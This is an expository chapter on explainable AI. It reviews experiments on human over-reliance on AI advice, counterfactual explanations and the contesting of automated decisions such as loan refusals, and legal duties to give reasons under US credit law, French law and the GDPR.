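Rudin argues for readable models partly on the grounds that people can find faults in them more easily. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a weighted sum much like the bank's loan formula. Some saw the formula and its prediction, while others saw only the prediction. The formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment.

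The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, had the same result. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without a model made better estimates than people with one.

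Seeing the two-input formula made people better at predicting the model's output. But on ordinary apartments they followed the model's advice no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-input version, even though they would have been more accurate if they had simply accepted the advice.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula no longer did worse. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and they corrected the model more than those who didn't. Seeing the formula made no significant difference in this experiment either.

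These results suggest that showing non-experts a formula alongside each prediction is a poor way to help them catch mistakes. They do not contradict the pneumonia project, where doctors used their medical knowledge to question the asthma rule before anyone applied it to patients.

### Right and wrong advice

Several early studies found that people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI in these studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their score, even if they had stopped thinking about the reviews.

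Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from an American law school admission test. One group saw the AI's recommendation and confidence level. Other groups also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review.

On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82% and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer scored 88%. Explanations made no significant difference on the other tasks either, even when a person had written them.

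Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, but the averages hide these opposite effects. Suppose the AI is right on 84 of 100 reviews, and explanations persuade a reader to accept two more of its right answers and two more of its wrong ones. Her score stays the same, but she catches two fewer of the AI's 16 mistakes. Researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance, and it matters a great deal when the person's job is to catch mistakes.

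On the book reviews, however, explaining the recommended answer improved accuracy on the AI's mistakes by 5%, possibly because most people could easily spot those mistakes on their own.

Bansal and colleagues also tried presenting the case for two different answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the unsure AI less often, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and their accuracy did not improve significantly.

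### Results across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare results across tasks, it used Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A positive value means that people working with AI did better than the comparison group.

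The same team has since built a system in which AI agents find new experiments, extract the numbers and update the analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the system's results for generative AI, which produces text or images.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Number of results | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI against people alone | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53 |
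| People with AI against the better of the two alone | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35 |
| Effect of including an explanation | Not significant | Larger gain over people alone |

In both analyses, AI helped people, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The 2026 figure for that comparison is based on only 171 results, because few experiments also measured the AI by itself.

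The finding about explanations is the main change, but it is weak evidence that people now catch more errors. Vaccaro and colleagues describe it as exploratory, since they tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. People could also do better than they would alone because explanations persuade them to follow an AI that is more accurate than they are, as in the early studies of fake reviews. The researchers also checked only 30 papers at each stage of their agents' work.

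In the 2024 analysis, how good people were at the task without help mattered more. People working with the AI did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One team, using the same design for three tasks, found both patterns. On pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

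*Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested a procedure in which a person and the AI judge each case separately, and a second person makes the decision when they disagree. Across 16 sets of experimental data from 1,423 people, this was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice with an explanation in 11 comparisons, about as accurate in two and less accurate in three. In one dataset, from expert dermatologists, explanations did not improve on plain advice, but the procedure raised accuracy by three percentage points.

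Explanations written by language models have not clearly done better. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only a prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among people who also read a neutral explanation, but lower among those who read explanations written to be persuasive.

### Why explanations often fail

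Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute their results to information overload: people who were busy with the formula may have overlooked the strange number of bathrooms. They also considered anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one already has in mind. In the first two experiments, participants had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own, and those who could see the formula guessed its high prediction more accurately. The fourth experiment left out this guess, and people without the warning still did worse when they saw the formula, which favours overload as the main cause.

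People may also take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) cites experiments in which adding an explanation, whatever its quality, increased trust. Bansal and colleagues' data fit this account, since explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers.

Sometimes an explanation contains too little new information to help. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two earlier studies by estimating how much an explanation could add to what people's judgements already reflected. The explanations added very little when people judged whether a text was positive, so it was unsurprising that people did not improve. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved decisions when the task was detecting deception.

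Whether people catch errors also depends on how long checking takes. If one refusal in 50 is wrong and a bank officer needs six minutes to check each refusal, he will spend five hours for every mistake he finds. An officer with a long queue may reasonably decide to trust the system. If an explanation cut each check to 30 seconds, he would need only 25 minutes per mistake.

### When an answer is easy to check

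*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested the effort account in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. The explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit, and when the advice was wrong, the path went through a wall.

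For small and medium mazes, people accepted wrong advice about as often with the highlighted path as without it. For the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, the path reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy. Solving a maze that size is slow, but checking whether a path crosses a wall is quick. People given written directions such as "left, left, up" instead accepted more wrong advice than people given the path, and did no better than people given no explanation. In another study, a larger reward for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

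The maze explanations were unusually good because they always contained visible proof of the mistake, which a heat map or a list of SHAP scores seldom provides. Fok and Weld argue that this difference explains most of the mixed results in the field. In five of the 29 tasks they compared from published experiments, the explanation let people check the answer, for example by pointing to the passage that answered a factual question. In all five, people working with the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone. They did so in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three they also did so when the AI gave just a recommendation and a confidence score. The evidence is limited because only five tasks let people check the answer, and Fok and Weld sorted the experiments after the results were known.

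On this view, even a perfectly faithful explanation may not help someone judge a decision. The full sum behind the refused applicant's score of 40 shows the bank officer how the formula produced that score, but not whether she would repay the loan, which nobody can check at the time of the decision. The officer can still check the facts behind the prediction. If the explanation gives the date and account number of the missed payment, he can look up the record and may find that it belongs to another customer.

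### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that governments rely too heavily on people to review the output of algorithms. He examined 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other policies for *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021). Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system. Washington State allows agencies to use facial recognition in some high-impact decisions only if there is "meaningful human review". Green concluded that most research contradicts the assumption that people can reliably oversee algorithms in this way.

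He also argued that these policies can make a faulty system acceptable. An agency might be unable to defend an inaccurate algorithm that made decisions by itself, but could adopt the same algorithm by promising that a caseworker would have the final say. The public would then have a false sense of security, and the agency could blame the caseworker when something went wrong.

Under Green's proposal, agencies could still use caseworkers and some algorithms, but they would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits a decision and provide evidence that the planned form of oversight works. They could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. Green would not allow an algorithm that is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights, even with a person in charge.

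One reply is that oversight fails because reviewers lack training, time and authority, which organisations could provide. Most of the experiments used people hired online for a few minutes, who may not represent experienced staff. In the 2026 meta-analysis, AI helped these online workers less than it helped other participants. The maze study also shows that people check more carefully when they have more to gain.

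Organisations can also change the procedure so that reviewers have to think before accepting advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested "cognitive forcing" measures, such as making people wait for an explanation. These reduced over-reliance more than showing explanations alone did, but mostly helped people who enjoy demanding thought. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that cognitive forcing also made people reject more correct advice, and that participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Staff might therefore resist the most effective procedures.

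There is less evidence about training. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) found only ten studies that gave people feedback on their performance during the main task. Feedback alone may not be enough. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every answer whether they were right, and explanations still did not improve their overall accuracy.

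The experiments provide almost no evidence about the effect of authority, because participants could overrule the AI without consequences. A caseworker who has to defend every disagreement to a manager is much less free to overrule it. More authority would not help her find mistakes, though it could help her act on the ones she finds.

Better working conditions might resolve Green's doubts about what people can do, but would not fix an unsuitable algorithm. They also cost money, so an agency that bought the system to save staff time has a reason not to provide them. An agency that claims its reviewers are effective could test them by adding cases with known errors to their ordinary work, then publish the share they catch.

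## Counterfactual explanations and challenging a decision

A person who loses out from a decision has more reason than a busy reviewer to look for mistakes in it, and she knows things about herself that the reviewer does not. A counterfactual explanation tells her which change in the inputs would have changed the decision, for example, "You would have got the loan if your income had been 50." Lenders can produce such statements easily and without revealing how their models work. The statements can help someone who wants a better decision next time, although the lender chooses which change to mention. They are much less help to someone who thinks the decision was wrong, because she usually needs to see her file, try other inputs on the model or submit new evidence.

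### Finding the nearest approved case

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed that organisations should give counterfactual explanations for any automated decision on request. Lawyers were then arguing about whether the European Union's new data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gave people a right to an explanation. The proposal was meant to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one later, whether or not the law gave them that right.

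The method reverses the training of a neural network. To find a counterfactual, an algorithm keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the inputs, looking for an invented case x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real applicant, x′ is the invented one, f is the model, y′ is the wanted output and d is the distance between x and x′. The first term penalises missing the wanted output, and the second penalises moving away from the real applicant. The program raises λ in steps until the model's output for x′ is close enough to y′.

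The distance adds up the changes to all the inputs, after dividing each change by the amount that input typically varies:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, which is the median distance between people's values for that input and the median value. Adding up the differences without squaring them tends to produce counterfactuals that change only one or two inputs, which are easy to read. Squaring the differences would favour small changes to many inputs.

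Wachter and colleagues showed how much the choice of distance matters with a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, entrance exam score and earlier grade average. They asked what would have to change for the network to predict an average result. With a plain squared distance, the answer for one strong student included an impossible earlier grade average of −1.6. Grade averages vary much less than exam scores, so even an absurd change in them added little to the distance. With the weighted distance, the student's grade average stayed at 3.7 and the exam score fell from 48 to 32.4.

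For the two Black students among the five examples, the counterfactuals also changed their race. The network would have given one of them an average prediction if the student had scored 33.5 on the exam instead of 28 and had been white. This shows that the network's prediction depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race made no difference, because it includes only some of the facts on which the decision depends.

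### Why firms and lawyers liked the idea

A firm can produce counterfactuals for a model of any complexity without disclosing the model. Each counterfactual reveals little about the model and nothing about other customers. Wachter and colleagues doubted that a network with millions of weights had any internal logic a layperson could grasp, so a law requiring firms to explain that logic might rule out many standard methods. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) adds that firms can generate counterfactual explanations automatically and that these explanations appear to satisfy the law in Europe and the United States.

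Lawyers could also see a use for counterfactual explanations in disputes. The GDPR lets people correct inaccurate data about themselves, but as Wachter and colleagues read it, a firm does not have to say which data affected a decision. Someone looking for an error might have to check tens of thousands of items. If a counterfactual mentions their income, they can check that first.

### Choosing which change to report

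Any one of four changes would have got the refused applicant her loan.

| Change | New score | What she might do if told |
|---|---|---|
| Income of 50 instead of 40 | 50 | Look for better-paid work |
| No debt instead of 20 | 50 | Repay the debt before applying again |
| No missed payment | 60 | Check the bank's record of the payment |
| A history with the bank | 60 | Open an account and wait |

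All four statements are true, but she would act differently depending on which one she was given. If the bank mentions only her income, she may spend a year looking for a better job and never find out that her file contains a missed payment. A bank that wants more account holders has a reason to mention only her lack of history.

The distance formula does not remove this choice. Suppose the median absolute deviation at one bank is 10 for both income and debt. The change in income then has a distance of 1 and the change in debt a distance of 2, so the bank reports the change in income. At another bank with the same loan formula but different customers, the median absolute deviation is 5 for income and 20 for debt. The distances are then 2 and 1, so this bank reports the change in debt. The median absolute deviation for missed payments is probably zero, since most customers have none, so the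 formula would divide by zero and somebody at the bank would have to pick a number instead.

None of these numbers measures how hard it would be for this applicant to earn another 10 thousand or repay 20. Barocas and colleagues argue that advice should be based on how hard a change is for the person, which differs from one person to the next. People also can't always change one input by itself. Someone who takes a better-paid job to raise his income starts again at zero on length of employment. If the lender's model also uses length of employment and the letter didn't mention it, he may follow the letter's advice and be refused again.

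The lender may also have retrained its model by the time he reapplies. Wachter and colleagues suggested that a lender could promise by contract to approve anyone who makes the stated change within a set period. Many lenders also set the interest rate, so they can choose which rate to base an explanation on. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender could choose the most profitable one.

More seriously, a search for easy changes tends to pass over facts that nobody can change. A decision might depend heavily on an applicant's race, and the letter might still tell her, truthfully, that a higher income would have been enough. She would then believe that the result had been under her control.

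The lender could give advice that suits her only if it knew about her health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to intrude on her private life to respect her choices. The lender could instead report many counterfactuals and let her choose, but each one reveals something about the model. An applicant who guessed that the formula was a weighted sum could work out from the first two rows of the table that debt counts half as much as income. Barocas and colleagues want the law to require firms to at least disclose how they generate their explanations. They also think a legal duty to act in the applicant's interests, like a lawyer's duty to a client, is worth exploring.

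### Recourse and contestability

Advice about income, debt or opening an account offers the applicant recourse. If she never missed a payment, she could instead use the statement about the missed payment to begin challenging the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes recourse as an attempt to change a future decision and contestability as a means of changing a past one.

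The bank gains when a refused applicant becomes a safer customer, so it has some reason to give good advice about recourse. But it may lose money and trust if a challenge succeeds, so it has a reason to withhold facts that would support one. Recourse also depends on things a person can change, whereas a complaint of discrimination usually concerns race, sex or age. A single counterfactual will therefore seldom serve both purposes.

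Computer scientists have worked mostly on recourse. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) attributes this partly to the lack of a precise definition of contestability and provides one.

### What makes a decision wrong

Their definition compares a bank's decision with two decisions it should have made by its own standards. Let y be 1 if the applicant would repay the loan and 0 if she would not.

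- The *normatively correct* decision is to approve her if y = 1.
- The *epistemically correct* decision is to approve her if p(x) > τ, where p(x) is the true share of people with her facts who repay and τ is the lowest chance of repayment the bank will accept.
- The *actual* decision is to approve her if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is what the bank has in her file.

Suppose a bank lends when the chance of repayment is above 80%, and 85% of people with the same facts as an applicant repay. Approving her would be epistemically correct. If the model estimates her chance at 70%, the bank refuses her, and she has an epistemic ground for contesting the refusal. She might still be one of the 15 in 100 who default, which nobody can know when the bank decides. In that case, the refusal would be normatively correct by luck.

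Freiesleben and colleagues use the bank's own standards because most disputes never reach a court. An applicant has a better chance in a negotiation if she can argue that the bank has not met a standard it already accepts. They acknowledge that this approach leaves out some of the most important complaints. A decision can be correct in both senses even if the bank's threshold is unreasonable or the data reflect past discrimination.

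They then rank the possible findings by how strongly each one supports reversing a decision, with the strongest first.

| Level | What someone has shown | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision misjudged this person | Evidence the model ignored |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision misjudged what this person's facts warrant | Wrong facts in the file; equally good models that disagree |
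| Somewhere contestability | The model decides some similar case wrongly | Counterfactuals or Anchors, together with intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is off for some similar case | LIME, together with intuition |

### Can intuition turn an explanation into a challenge?

Legal scholars have been more hopeful about explanations. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas made the most detailed case for this view in 2018, arguing that explanations can help people challenge a decision when they combine them with their own intuitions. For example, if an explanation shows that asking for a bigger loan improves an applicant's chances, she needs no training to see that something is odd.

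Freiesleben and colleagues found a case like this in a public dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants. Their model, a large decision tree, refused someone who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME's weighted sum also gave the amount requested a positive weight. The researchers had searched all the refused applicants for the closest counterfactual, so the case is extreme. The tree was also a poor model, since it was right 68% of the time and approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time.

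Even so, the applicant cannot conclude that the refusal was wrong. If two nearly identical applications deserve the same answer, the model got one of them wrong, but the mistake may have been the approval at 1,382. Nearly identical applications also do not always deserve the same answer. A lender has a good reason to treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently, even if they are alike in every other way.

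A hypothetical model with a single input, x, illustrates the same point about LIME. An applicant's true chance of repayment is x, and the bank approves anyone whose estimated chance is above 0.5. The model's estimate is 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x otherwise. At x = 0.6 the estimate is 0.8, and it falls as x rises, although the true chance goes up. LIME would report this reversed slope accurately. Yet the model correctly approves everyone with x between 0.5 and 0.7, so the explanation reveals bad estimates that lead to no bad decisions nearby.

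The third method, Anchors, looks for a short list of facts that, when they hold, almost always keep the decision the same. A smaller tree trained on the German data refused everyone with certain kinds of current account who wanted a loan of more than 31.5 months. Someone might believe that good savings justify a long loan. Ten people in the training data had good savings and also fell under the tree's refusal rule, so if that belief is right, the model is wrong about people like them. Whether it is wrong about the person complaining depends on whether the belief holds for her.

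Much of the disagreement with Selbst and Barocas is about how much a challenge has to prove. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence sufficient to start a review from evidence sufficient to overturn a decision, and they think the first is enough for contestability. By that standard, the applicant who asked for 1,344 has a good case, because a reviewer should want to know why the model prefers a larger loan. Freiesleben and colleagues agree that such conflicts can be a starting point, but they consider it a weak one because most models are wrong about someone similar to the applicant.

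Their proofs also concern only intuitions about accuracy. If a bank rejected an applicant but would have approved her had she been white, with everything else the same, she can object that race should have had no influence. She does not have to show that the model misjudged her chance of repaying.

### Correcting the file

The simplest strong evidence is a mistake in the bank's data. If the applicant never missed a payment, her correct score is 60, and she should have got the loan. She can win her challenge without disputing any part of the formula, and the bank could defend its decision only by questioning its own model.

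Correcting an error changes the decision only if the error is large enough. If the bank recorded her debt as 20 when it was 18, the corrected score is 41 and she is still refused. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend letting people see the information used about them and run a limited number of corrected or altered versions through the model.

A counterfactual is an inefficient way to find errors in the data or calculations behind a decision. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it finds that her debt-to-income ratio is too high. That figure might be wrong because of a clerical error, old data or a mistake in the formula. If the bank told her the ratio she needed, she could calculate that hers was already low enough. But the bank cannot know which counterfactual will reveal an error it has not noticed. It would do better to show every applicant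 their file and ask whether it is correct.

### Equally good models that disagree

Rudin used predictive multiplicity to argue that a readable model is often available. Predictive multiplicity also gives applicants a reason to question decisions. Suppose a second formula fits the bank's data equally well but subtracts 8 instead of 20 for a newcomer's missed payment. The applicant's score is now 30 + 40 − 10 − 8 = 52, and she gets the loan, so her refusal depended on which formula the bank adopted.

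The choice between such models can depend solely on the random numbers that start the training. Freiesleben and colleagues count models as equally good if they come from the same selection process and all reach the required accuracy. They propose that the bank draw a random sample of these models and tell the applicant how many would have approved her. The bank would draw the sample without looking at her data, so that no one could search for a model that gave the answer they wanted.

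If the file is accurate, the sample gives an estimate of a lower limit on the risk of error:

chance of an epistemically wrong decision ≥ the smaller of the share that approve and the share that refuse

If 70 of 100 models refuse her and 30 approve her, the lower limit on the share of models that are wrong is 30%. The 30 are wrong if she should be refused, and the 70 are wrong if she should be approved.

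This figure is the risk the bank ran when it picked a model at random, before anyone knew what that model would decide. It is not the chance that this refusal was wrong. If refusing her was correct, it is still correct even though 30 models disagree. The limit never exceeds 50%, and it is zero when all the models agree, even if they are all wrong. For example, every model in the pneumonia project could have classed an asthmatic patient as low risk for the same bad reason. Freiesleben and colleagues count disagreement between models as one kind of evidence that can justify a reversal, but it seems a better reason for having a person review the case, especially when the models are almost evenly split.

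### Evidence the model left out

The applicant may also have evidence that the formula doesn't use, such as six years of rent paid on time, so her score would be 40 with or without it. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts overruling evidence if they change which decision is correct. Here, her chance of repaying is below the bank's threshold given only the facts in the formula, but above it once her rent payments are included. Similarly, if software flags a student's essay for cheating, the student could produce earlier drafts.

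This comes closest to showing that the bank misjudged the person herself, because it adds more facts about her. She also has to do most of the work. The bank has no model for weighing six years of rent, so she has to persuade someone, and the two sides may end up negotiating.

Freiesleben and colleagues offer a proof that, with the best possible predictions, using more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively wrong decisions. The proof works for a threshold of 50%, but not for every threshold. Suppose 90 of 100 applicants will repay, and a bank requires a chance of repayment above 85%. It approves them all and makes 10 mistakes. New evidence divides them into 50 who are certain to repay and 50 of whom 40 will. The bank now refuses the second group, which avoids 10 bad loans but turns away 40 people who would have repaid. For a bank that gives this much weight to avoiding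 defaults, the change is an improvement, but wrong decisions rise from 10 to 40. Extra evidence serves the bank's aims on average, and it can count against applicants as well as for them.

Training many models, answering queries and reading submissions all cost money, and the queries may expose trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that it may be questionable for an organisation to automate a decision if it can't support challenges to it. They add that the GDPR arguably already gives people rights to all three kinds of evidence.

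### Letting the applicant ask the questions

Huang and Grote start from the reasons why a decision might be wrong and ask how well a counterfactual would reveal each one. One reason is an error like the one in Aisha's file. Another is discrimination, which the right counterfactual can be powerful in challenging. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skilled service jobs, and employers' software rejected him because of his personality test results. To challenge this, he needed to know that better results would have got him an interview. He also had to show that his illness had lowered his results and that it did not affect his work, and he had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point. Another applicant with the same counterfactual but no such reports might have had no case.

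An employer that wanted to rule out discrimination would have to test combinations of characteristics as well as each one alone. A model that rejects a Black woman might still reject her if she were a white woman or a Black man, but accept her if she were a white man. Covering every combination takes three tests for two characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

A model can also be accurate in general but wrong about someone unusual. In a hypothetical case, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that he is vegan. Vegan diets often contain little iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. He can argue that the usual reasoning does not apply to him, though he needs to know a fair amount of medicine to do so. His argument is a good reason for a review, but it doesn't prove the prediction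 wrong, because thalassaemia can also cause fatigue.

Because the bank or employer can choose the counterfactuals that suit it, Huang and Grote propose that the person affected should choose them. She would get a limited number of queries to test her own suspicions. The refused loan applicant could ask whether she would have been approved without the missed payment and, if so, demand to see the record. This is close to the access that Freiesleben and colleagues recommend for checking facts, but it would also let her ask about race or age.

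The limit on queries is meant to stop people from collecting enough answers to reconstruct the model or infer private information from it. But a person can use up her queries on the wrong questions. Behm, for example, may not have realised that his illness had anything to do with the test. Huang and Grote would therefore give people a model card, a short document that describes how a model works and performs. The card could be extended to list the inputs that usually matter most. They would also provide case workers who know the system, the law and earlier disputes and can suggest what to ask.

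Case workers would remove much of the cost advantage that made counterfactuals attractive. Huang and Grote do not say how much expense is reasonable or who should employ the case workers. If the bank employed them, they would depend on it for their jobs while advising applicants on how to challenge its decisions.

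## Legal duties to give reasons for automated decisions

In many countries, the law requires lenders and some other organisations to give reasons for decisions such as refusing a loan. The first of these duties, which date from the 1970s, long before deep learning, entitle a person to learn which facts counted against her. Later European laws and rulings add a right to learn how those facts affected the decision and, often, to have a person reconsider it. Few of these duties require an organisation to show that its decision was right, and some scholars think they therefore give people very little protection.

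### Refusing credit in the United States

The U.S. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (1974) prohibited lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, but it did not require them to explain a refusal. Congress added that duty in the *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976*, which also extended the ban to race, religion, national origin and age. According to a White House summary of the bill (Ford Library, 1976), a lender had to answer every application within 30 days and give specific reasons to any refused applicant who asked. The Senate committee behind the bill hoped that reasons would discourage discrimination, teach people where their credit was weak and let them correct a lender that had acted on wrong information.

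Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now administers for most lenders, contains the details. According to the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender cannot satisfy the duty by telling an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score or that the decision followed the lender's internal policy. The bank in the loan example therefore could not just write, "You scored 40 and needed 50."

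The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender scored. The lender cannot leave out a principal reason, such as the age of the applicant's car, even if she will not see what it has to do with repaying a loan. However, the lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough without "too short". The commentary also states that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. American law thus required a degree of faithfulness from credit explanations decades before computer scientists had a word for it, but did not require the explanations to justify the decision.

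A scoring formula does not identify the principal reasons for a decision, so the lender needs a way to pick them. Under the commentary, the lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with either the average among people who only just passed or the average among all applicants. The averages below are invented.

| Part of the score | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
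|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +40 | +35 | +55 |
| Debt | −10 | −10 | −5 |
| Missed payment and no history | −20 | −5 | −2 |

Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant falls short only on the last row, by 15 points. Compared with all applicants, she falls short by 18 points on the last row, 15 on income and 5 on debt. Only a bank that uses the second method can tell her that her income was a principal reason. The choice of reference matters here, as it does for Shapley values, but the regulator has narrowed the options, so the bank could not compare her with a single newcomer picked to make the penalty disappear.

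The notice may still mislead her if the bank lists "missed payment" and "no history with the bank" as separate reasons, because the penalty applies only when both are present.

The duty falls on the creditor, which the Justice Department's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act* page defines as anyone who regularly extends, renews or arranges credit. A firm that only sells the bank its scoring software does not fit that definition. Under the US Code, as published by govinfo, a creditor that breaks the rules must compensate the applicant for her actual losses. A court can add punitive damages of up to $10,000 in an individual case. In a class action, these are limited to $500,000 or 1% of the creditor's net worth, whichever is less, according to LegalFix's *§ 1691e. Civil liability*. Congress set these amounts in 1976, and they are small for a large bank today. An applicant who proves that her notice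 was defective does not automatically get the loan.

### France in 1978 and Europe in 1995

France took a broader approach in a law enacted in January 1978, the final text of which is the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977). The law barred courts from basing a judgement of someone's behaviour on an automated profile of their personality. Government offices and private firms could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for their judgement. Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest the information *and the reasoning* used in automated processing when an organisation held the results against them.

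This covered employers and welfare offices as well as lenders, and it gave people both the right to know and the right to object. It did not specify how much of its reasoning an organisation had to reveal, and European lawyers were still trying to settle that question almost fifty years later.

The law also created an independent commission of 17 members that could hear complaints, inspect premises, demand documents, issue warnings and report offences to a prosecutor. No company or minister could refuse to cooperate with it on any ground, and computer specialists who testified before it did not have to keep their employers' secrets. Anyone who processed personal data without the required public notice or declaration risked up to three years in prison.

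Under a less famous provision of the law, if someone disputed a record about herself, the organisation had to prove that the record was right, unless she had supplied it or agreed to it. This would have helped the applicant more than a long explanation, because a bank that could not prove the missed payment would have had to delete the record of it. The right to know the reasoning was originally in Article 3, but did not stay there. A consolidated version of the law in the Sénat's *Épreuve sur dossier à option* (2019), an examination paper for its administrators, shows that a 2004 reform had filled that article with definitions.

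The European Union's 1995 data protection directive required every member state to put rights concerning automated decisions into its own law. Article 15 gave people the right not to face a significant decision based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate things such as their creditworthiness or performance at work, with exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law. Article 12 let them ask the organisation for "knowledge of the logic involved". National law had to include compensation and penalties for breaches. The preamble allowed organisations to protect trade secrets, but not by refusing all information.

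National courts gave companies wide discretion over what to disclose. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided that SCHUFA, the country's main credit bureau, had to tell a woman what data it held about her but could keep the weights in its scoring formula secret.

### Did the GDPR contain a right to explanation?

The GDPR replaced the directive in 2018 and applies directly in every member state. Article 22 restricts decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and rest solely on automated processing. An organisation can make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

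Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to tell people about such decisions when they collect the data, or soon after they obtain it from someone else. They must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and likely consequences of the processing. Article 15 gives people the right to the same information on request. The phrase "an explanation of the decision" appears only in recital 71. Recitals are part of the preamble, and courts can use them to interpret the articles, but they are not binding by themselves.

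In *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"* (2016), Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that the GDPR would in effect create a right to an explanation. They expected this to cause trouble for companies that used opaque models and to give computer scientists a reason to design better ones.

In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied by distinguishing an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of one decision. The bank gives the first if it writes that it considers income, debt, missed payments and history with the bank, and the second if it writes that a missed payment by a newcomer lowered this applicant's score by 20 points. They argued that the GDPR guaranteed only the first. Legislators had considered putting a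 right to an explanation in the binding text but left it in the preamble. The notices under Articles 13 and 14 also reach people before any decision exists, so they can describe only the system, and Article 15 uses the same wording.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), arguing that information is meaningful only if the person can do something with it, and in particular if it helps her use her right to contest the decision. They also thought it was hard to separate an explanation of the system from an explanation of the decision, because someone who knows how a fixed system works and which data went into it can work out her own result.

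They are plainly right about the bank's formula, since the applicant can do the sum herself. But a general description of a large neural network that a layperson could read would not let her reproduce the decision, so the distinction still matters for the systems that are hardest to explain. The argument from the articles' identical wording is also weaker than it looks, because a person can make an Article 15 request after a decision, when there is a result to explain.

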